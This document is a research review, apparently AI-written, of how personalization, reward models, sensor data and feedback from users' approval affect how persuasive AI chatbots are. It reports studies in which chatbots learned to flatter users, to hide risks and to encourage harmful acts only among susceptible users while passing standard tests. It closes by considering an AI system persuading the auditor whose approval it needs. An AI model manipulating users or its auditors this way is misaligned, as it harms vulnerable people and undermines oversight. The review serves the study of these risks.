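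Matching had much smaller effects on political ads. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, British participants rated how persuasive ten ads were on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers measured the mismatch between each ad's appeal to openness and the reader's own openness. Each additional standard deviation of mismatch lowered the rating by 0.07 or 0.08 points for real Facebook ads, 0.03 for ads that ChatGPT had rewritten to suit more open or less open readers, and 0.01 for GPT-3's versions. The effect for GPT-3's versions narrowly missed statistical significance.

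The researchers call these effects small but argue that they add up. In their simulation, replacing a typical mismatch with a perfect match would persuade 2,490 more people out of every 100,000. But they counted anyone who rated the ad above the middle of the scale as persuaded, and someone can find an ad persuasive without changing their opinion. The researchers cite a correlation of 0.41 between such ratings and people's attitudes or intentions, so a gain in ratings may produce a smaller change in opinions, or none.

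Matching also affected ratings more than money in the studies by Matz and colleagues. When 320 people each saw one iPhone ad and one political speech, they rated matching messages as more effective, but matching had no clear effect on what they said they would pay or donate.

In *LLM-Generated Ads*, Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) tested one-line phone ads that GPT-3.5 wrote for people high in openness or neuroticism. Open people rated the ad meant for them 4.14 out of 5, while other people rated it 3.71. Neurotic people rated their ad 3.84, while others rated it 4.00, a difference that could be due to chance. This is weak evidence about tailoring, because the researchers compared how different people rated the same ad, and open people might like phone ads more than others do.

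The second experiment compared human-made ads with ads whose text came from newer models (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 or Llama 4). Both kinds used the same general technique, such as an expert's endorsement or a claim that the phone is popular. The 800 participants preferred the AI ad 59.1% of the time, even though the models had no information about them. However, one of the researchers had picked the best AI versions, and the two experiments differed in too many ways for a fair comparison.

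### The cost of a wrong guess

Matz and colleagues acknowledge that research hasn't settled whether matching a message to a person makes it more persuasive or mismatching makes it less so. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) tested matched, mismatched and generic messages. In two experiments, with 658 and 642 Americans, each participant saw six social media posts asking for donations to cancer charities and could divide a 10-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. GPT-4.5 wrote three of the posts and people wrote the other three.

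Of the three posts from each source, one was generic, one suited the participant's age group, gender, politics and religiosity, and one was falsely personalized to suit the opposite kind of person. For example, an older, religious, conservative man would see a post written for a young, nonreligious, left-wing woman.

In the first experiment, personalized posts raised no more than generic ones, and falsely personalized posts raised less. In the second, personalized posts received an average of 13.7% of the bonus, generic posts 11.1% and falsely personalized posts 11.0%. Compared with generic posts, false personalization therefore hurt only in the first experiment, and accurate personalization helped only in the second. GPT-4.5's posts were the same in both experiments, so the change must come from chance, the different participants, or the new human writers, who wrote for people like themselves.

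In the second experiment, participants rated GPT-4.5's personalized posts 4.93 out of 7 for persuasiveness, its generic posts 4.94 and its falsely personalized posts 4.55. The first experiment had the same pattern. GPT-4.5 apparently adapted its posts enough to make them less persuasive to the wrong readers, but this did not make them more persuasive than generic posts to the intended readers. For human-written posts, the type of personalization made no clear difference to the ratings.

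A real persuader would rarely be wrong about all four characteristics at once, as these posts were. But errors in one or two are common when a model has to guess. If a correct guess helps only a little and a wrong one hurts more, a persuader with unreliable information may do better with a generic message.

The amounts of money were also tiny. The 2.6-percentage-point gain in the second experiment was about a quarter of a cent. Because each participant divided one bonus among six posts, personalized posts may have taken money from other charities without increasing the total. The results don't show what would happen if a person saw only one appeal.

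### Political arguments

Experiments on political opinions have mostly found that tailoring a message to the individual adds little to its persuasiveness. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, inserted people's data into GPT-4's prompts so that it could write each person a message in real time. The messages were persuasive, but on the whole no more so than untargeted ones. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that on controversial American issues, neither customized nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

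In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts agree with their critics that their study doesn't prove personalization is ineffective. They had tested only one model and one way of prompting it with demographic attributes, and they thought later systems might do better.

The strongest evidence that knowing the individual aids persuasion comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, published in 2025 using data collected between December 2023 and April 2024. 900 Americans debated GPT-4 or another person for ten minutes on questions such as whether students should wear uniforms. The researchers randomly assigned the question and the side. Some opponents received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and party. Participants rated their agreement from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

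The table shows how each kind of opponent changed the odds that participants ended up agreeing more with the other side, compared with a human opponent who had no personal information about them.

| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal facts | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 without them | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| Person with personal facts | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

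The 81.2% figure combines the effect of personalization with the effect of debating an AI. Comparing the first two rows isolates the effect of personalization. The odds were about 49% higher when GPT-4 had the facts than when it didn't (1.812 divided by 1.219). The difference was just significant (P = 0.04), which implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly 2% to nearly 120%.

The participants may also have persuaded themselves. They had to argue for a side they might not have agreed with, and in every condition except personalized GPT-4, their opinions tended to shift toward that side. So personalized GPT-4 may have worked partly by weakening that tendency.

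The researchers don't know why the personal facts helped. GPT-4's writing style was very similar with and without them, so they suspect it raised different issues with different people. Human debaters who received the same facts did no better than those who didn't, perhaps because they had to read and use them during a timed debate.

Other studies can't yet confirm the result. Only one of the 12 estimates in the meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues involves personalization, and it comes from this same experiment.

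### Three methods with the same small gain

The most precise estimate comes from the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, who tested three methods of personalization. The first put the person's opinion, on a scale from 0 to 100, and their explanation of it in the model's prompt. The second further trained models on conversations accompanied by this information and nine demographic and political facts about the person. The third used a reward model, trained to score candidate replies by how much they were expected to change a person's opinion. The reward model had the same personal information as the second method and chose among at least 12 candidates at each turn.

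The average gain was 0.43 points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64) and was similar for each method. Choosing among candidate replies is close to the situation in the formula, but the reward model chose many times in one conversation, so the formula applies only roughly. A gain of 0.43 from 12 options implies that r × s is about 0.26. If people's responses vary by 2 points (s), the correlation (r) would be 0.13. If the predictions were perfect, responses would vary by only about a quarter of a point.

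These results are some evidence that the information had limited value for choosing arguments, or that people respond in much the same way. If the models had only been using the information poorly, we might expect at least one of three such different methods to do much better. But all the models were from spring 2025 or earlier and could share a weakness that newer ones don't have.

By a standard conversion, the 49% higher odds in the debate experiment correspond to about 0.2 standard deviations, or around 3 to 5 points on a 100-point scale. That is roughly ten times the gain that Hackenburg and colleagues found.

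Sample size probably explains part of the gap. In the debate experiment, 150 people faced GPT-4 with personal facts and 150 faced it without them. If opinions vary by 15 points after adjusting for where people started, a difference between groups of this size has to be at least 3.4 points to be statistically significant. If the true gain were 0.43 points, the experiment would usually miss it, and any significant gain it found would be at least eight times too large. Reliably detecting a gain that small would take about 19,000 people in each group.

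The gain may also have been larger in the debates because the messages were shorter. The researchers told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each of the three stages. A chatbot that can make 25 claims may eventually reach the argument that matters to its listener, but six sentences leave room for only a few arguments, so knowing the listener may matter most when the message is short. But the two experiments differed in many other ways, including the country, the topics and the assigned sides, so the comparison is only suggestive. Researchers could test the idea directly by varying message length and personal information in the same experiment.

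### Traits and reasons

In a critique of Hackenburg and Margetts, Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz argue that tailoring to demographics or opinions should help only if people consider them important to who they are. They recommend using personality or moral values instead. Their argument could explain why demographic tailoring did little in politics, but it can't explain the debate experiment, where GPT-4 had only demographic facts. The small effects of matching political ads to openness, a personality trait, also give their case little support.

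How a model uses the information also matters. In *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), 407 people in Britain read about a fictional city that needed flood barriers. Experts recommended setting aside money for the project's risks, and an assistant running on GPT-5.4 then argued that the experts had overestimated the risks. It gave everyone the same arguments, but for some people it explained them with analogies from their job, studies or hobbies. For some, it also added praise and emojis.

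The plain assistant was the most persuasive. Adding only the analogies reduced its effect on people's confidence in the experts by about 7 points out of 100, though this estimate is uncertain, with an interval from about 1 to 14 points. Adding only the warmth reduced the effect by about the same amount. With both, the effect was 3.6 points smaller than the plain version's, a difference that could be due to chance. The additions had no detectable effect on people's decisions, alone or together. With every version, more than half of those who had first approved the experts' budget rejected it after the chat.

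Yazan and colleagues suggest that the analogies diluted the arguments, since they made the answers about 21 words longer without adding anything about the budget. The assistant also said that it was using the person's background, which may have seemed artificial. The personalization changed only how the arguments were presented. Choosing a different argument for each person might have worked better.

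A persuader can choose arguments based on someone's traits or on the reasons they give. A campaign that knows only that the woman commutes might tell her about shorter journeys. If she says the track would cut through her brother's farm, a chatbot can discuss compensation or another route. It doesn't need to infer her traits, because she has stated her objection.

The 2025 experiments don't show whether answering a person's own reasons makes a chatbot more persuasive. All three personalization methods used people's explanations of their opinions, and none gained more than a point. But the unpersonalized chatbot could learn those reasons during the conversation, which lasted an average of seven turns, and respond to any objection the person typed. The experiments therefore measured what a chatbot gains from having the reasons before the conversation starts, which could be very little even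 if answering them matters a great deal. The forum experiment had the same limitation, since even the AI without personal attributes could read the poster's explanation.

Answering objections may be one reason conversations in the 2025 experiments moved opinions more than single messages did. Researchers could test this by comparing two chatbots that make the same number of claims, one addressing the person's own objections and the other addressing objections somebody else raised.

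Studies in which every chatbot personalizes its arguments can't show how much personalization adds to persuasion. Yazan and colleagues point to the experiments on voters by Hause Lin's team. In three of them, an analysis after the fact identified personalization as the most effective strategy, but all the chatbots were using information about the voter. A fourth experiment added a group without personalized answers and found no significant difference. The experiment in which GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories can't show personalization's contribution either, because it personalized every persuasive conversation.

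Knowing what someone wants may matter more when they are choosing between specific options. In the MindGames experiments, o3 seemed to do much better when it could see what its human targets cared about, though the size of the advantage was uncertain. A target's preferences largely determined which facts would help in those experiments. A technician deciding whether to reset a password may be in a similar position. If he is worried about being blamed, a promise that his manager has approved the request addresses that worry, while 20 facts about the company's password policy may not.

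## Learning from people's reactions instead of modeling them first

A caller who doesn't know that a technician is worried about being blamed can try one approach, hear him hesitate, and try another. So a persuader that learns from reactions might do well even if it starts with a poor model of the target. It can learn during one conversation, from conversations with many other people, or over months with the same person.

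### Within one conversation

In the earlier example, only one of 20 arguments for a railway line will persuade a given resident. A chatbot that tries them in random order and learns only whether each one worked needs 10.5 attempts on average. If the arguments fall into four groups of five, such as money or property, and the resident answers the first failed argument by naming the group she cares about, the average falls to 3.75 attempts, even though the chatbot knew nothing about her beforehand. This works only if she is willing to say what she cares about and the chatbot understands her answer.

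Sensors could give models data on reactions that people don't put into words. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people wore a virtual-reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size. Each had four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, an old model by then, which argued against opinions they held. In two of the conversations, the model received data on how much the person's heart rate and pupil size had varied during each reply, and was instructed to infer the person's state and adapt its tone. Participants learned about this only after the first two conversations.

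Before they knew, participants rated the chatbot's persuasiveness 3.75 out of 7 with the signals and 2.33 without them. Across all four conversations, opinions moved toward the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 cases with the signals and 12 of 46 without them. On a seven-point scale, the average shift was 0.57 points larger with the signals (95% interval 0.06 to 1.07).

On a 100-point scale, 0.57 would be about 9.5 points, more than 20 times the average gain from personal information in the 2025 experiments. A gain that large from a heart-rate sensor is hard to believe, and the interval extends down to about one point.

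The model's instructions, rather than the signals, may have caused the difference. The model was told to infer the person's state only when it had the signals, and those instructions alone could have changed its style. With the signals, 68% of its replies contained a question mark, compared with 92% without them, and participants may have found a more assertive chatbot more persuasive.

The signals affected what the model wrote. In a preliminary test, judges saw adaptation to emotion in 99.6% of their judgments when the model had both signals and instructions, but in 15.1% when it had instructions alone. This result doesn't show that the model read anyone's emotions correctly. Researchers could test whether it did by sometimes sending it another person's heart rate.

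### Learning from many conversations

A persuader can also learn from other people's reactions before it meets the target. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model to predict the change in belief from the conversation so far. The model was a version of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 earlier conversations between GPT-4o and participants. The chatbot then sent whichever of its 12 or more candidate replies had the highest predicted effect.

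| Chatbots | Gain from the reward model (points) |
|---|---|
| Open models, second experiment | +2.32 |
| Companies' own models, second experiment | −0.08 |
| Companies' own models, third experiment | +0.80 |
| Companies' own models, weighted average | +0.63 |

The method raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from roughly 6 points to 9, about the same as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Training open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations added only 0.26 points, which could be due to chance. Some of those conversations probably succeeded because the participant was easy to persuade, an advantage that imitation would not reproduce.

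The companies' models may have gained less because their candidate replies were more alike. Under the formula in the previous section, halving the variation in the candidates' effects roughly halves the gain. The third experiment used 20 candidates instead of 12, but by the same formula, this increases the gain by only about 15%. The reward model chose only among replies written under the same instructions. Choosing between, say, a story and a list of facts might have produced a larger gain.

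### What the reward model learned about people

The reward model predicts what people will believe after reading a reply, so it is a model of people, learned from their reactions instead of from a theory of persuasion. Most of what it learned was probably about people in general rather than particular groups or individuals, because a participant's opinions, reasons and background facts helped it very little in choosing replies.

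However, even without that information, the reward model had access to the participant's messages. It could have learned, for example, that a reply about compensation works well after someone mentions a farm, which would help it adapt to an individual from the conversation alone. Hiding the participant's messages from the reward model would show how much of the gain depends on them.

The reward model also seems to have learned more than a preference for replies with many claims. It added 1.15 claims per conversation for the open models. At 0.30 points per claim, the figure from the comparison of instructions, those claims would explain only about 0.35 of the 2.32 points. The rest could come from better arguments or clearer writing, but not from greater accuracy, since the share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 percentage points.

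### Training on users' approval

Training the reward model required participants to rate their opinions before and after each conversation. Companies that run chatbots rarely have such ratings, but they do have data on whether users approve of responses, such as clicks on a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. A model trained on approval learns what users like, which may differ from what changes their minds.

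In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what such training might teach. They had language models play users and rate the replies of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot with safety training. They then trained the chatbot to give more replies like the highly rated ones and fewer like the poorly rated ones, and repeated the process several times.

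In one setting, simulated users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as returning to drugs. Some approved when the chatbot encouraged them, and their background descriptions made them seem gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Others approved of sound advice, and their descriptions made them seem independent. Even when only 2% of users were in the first group, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behavior in that group while giving the others appropriate advice. It also learned to do this when the descriptions didn't state that the users were gullible.

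The chatbot had learned to tell two groups of users apart, not to model each person in detail. Nobody had told it which users to treat differently, and it only needed a clue that correlated with a different pattern of approval.

The training also taught the chatbot to change what users did. In another setting, users were undecided about a harmful action, such as trying cigarettes, and later rated the chatbot more highly if they had gone ahead and enjoyed it. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, and more users went ahead. Williams and colleagues call this setup unrealistic, but it shows how training on user approval could reward persuasion as well as agreement.

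Attempts to prevent these behaviors had mixed results. When a second model removed harmful conversations from the training data, a booking chatbot stopped telling users that failed bookings had succeeded, but learned to talk them out of booking instead. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language didn't detect the therapy chatbot's selective behavior, which would rarely appear in a test that didn't include the kind of user who triggers it.

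The main limitation is that all the users were simulated, so the chatbot may have learned how Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini rate replies when they play gullible people, rather than how real people would. Training also covered only one or two exchanges at a time because it became unstable over longer conversations, so the study is not evidence that a chatbot would learn to manipulate someone gradually.

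The best-known case with real users is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training signals. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. Users in small trials before the release had seemed to like it. OpenAI began withdrawing the update after three days. The company thinks the ratings probably contributed to the behavior, but the update also changed several other things, including how the model used memory, so the case doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings.

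Later research suggests that human preferences only partly explain sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them when it shouldn't. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human judgments about which reply was better. In Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users vote, the preferred reply was more agreeable than the alternative in 28.4% of comparisons and less agreeable in 19.8%. The preference for agreement was stronger when users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters. In a collection from five countries, designed to capture diverse values, people slightly preferred the less agreeable reply to such claims. What a model learns from feedback therefore depends on who gives it and what they are asked to judge.

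Models can also flatter users before any training on preferences. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three families of open models after each stage of training. Models trained only to follow instructions already scored at least 92% as high on sycophancy as they did after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. But this training used fixed data sets, so the study doesn't show what happens when a company repeatedly retrains a chatbot on its users' approval, as OpenAI did in part and Williams and colleagues simulated.

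Flattery doesn't require much insight, either. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes a study of 11 models that, in 48% of cases, supported whichever side of a moral conflict the user took. To do this, the models only had to identify the user's side. None of this later work tests whether real users' approval can teach a model to single out susceptible people.

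### Assistants with memory

An assistant that remembers its user can learn from that person's reactions over months. It might keep a short profile of the user, search old conversations, or do both. Good evidence shows that such information changes what models write, but there is very little evidence on whether it makes them more persuasive.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models questions written to draw them into undeserved agreement with people from particular backgrounds. Placing a matching profile just before the question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points. Another person's profile made little difference, so the models were responding to the profile's content. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

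The profile had less effect when a long conversation separated it from the question. It added 3.87 points after a conversation about science, mathematics and coding, and 1.82 after one that fit the person in the profile, perhaps because that conversation already contained much of the same information. Conversations about a person's life raised inappropriate agreement even without a profile or when they came from someone else.

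The people in these tests were invented, and nobody measured whether agreement affected a real user's beliefs. Agreement could make an assistant less persuasive later, when changing a user's mind requires disagreeing, or it could build trust that the assistant can then use. OpenAI has seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but has no evidence that it does so broadly.

Some experiments do follow people over time. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), participants talked with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers report that emotional support from AI shifted people's preferences even when they hadn't chosen it. The researchers varied the topic and whether people typed or spoke, but not whether the chatbot remembered them, and they didn't assign the chatbot a position to argue for.

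*Talk2AI* (2026) comes closer to testing repeated persuasion. It is a data set of conversations between AI and 770 Italian adults in four rounds, with persuasion measured after each session. The data could help show whether the effects of repeated conversations build up or people become more resistant. To measure what memory adds, researchers would need to randomly assign people to chatbots that either remember earlier sessions or start afresh, with both arguing for the same positions.

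### When feedback makes up for a poor start

The case for feedback is strongest when a persuader can learn from many people. For open models, the reward model's gain was more than five times the average gain from personal information. A company whose chatbot talked to 100 million people once a week would collect 56,283 conversations in about six minutes. A poor initial model of people would then matter little, as long as the company could measure what it wanted to change.

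Learning about one person is much slower. Suppose an assistant compares two ways of arguing with the same user, whose opinions vary by about 5 points from day to day for unrelated reasons. If one way is 5 points better, the assistant would usually need about 16 conversations with each to detect the difference, which would take a month at one conversation a day. If it is only 1 point better, the assistant would need about 390 with each, which would take more than two years. Clear replies would speed this up, but the user's opinions and circumstances would also change in the meantime.

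Reactions can mislead. A user may type "good point" to be polite, or give a thumbs-up because a reply was pleasant. A persuader needs some understanding of people to tell these reactions from real changes of mind, so feedback doesn't remove the need to model the target.

Another problem is that persuasive effects can fade. In the study of expert persuaders by Hackenburg and colleagues, only about 14% of AI's immediate effect remained months later. By contrast, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports effects that persisted for at least two weeks. A reward model trained on immediate ratings would give higher scores to arguments with large initial effects, and these may not be the arguments whose effects last. A campaign that wanted lasting changes would have to wait months for each round of results.

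Feedback helps least when the target decides only once. A technician who becomes suspicious may hang up and warn his colleagues, so the caller learns what went wrong too late to use it on him. A fraudster can apply the lesson at another company, but an AI system that needs one particular auditor's approval has nobody else to approach. It might still have learned from earlier contact with that auditor.

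Such a system could practice on simulated auditors first, but the practice is only as useful as the simulation is accurate, which brings back the problem of modeling the target. Williams and colleagues had a small version of this problem when they simulated users deciding whether to take a harmful action. Llama-3-8B didn't simulate the users' feedback realistically enough, so they used GPT-4o-mini instead.
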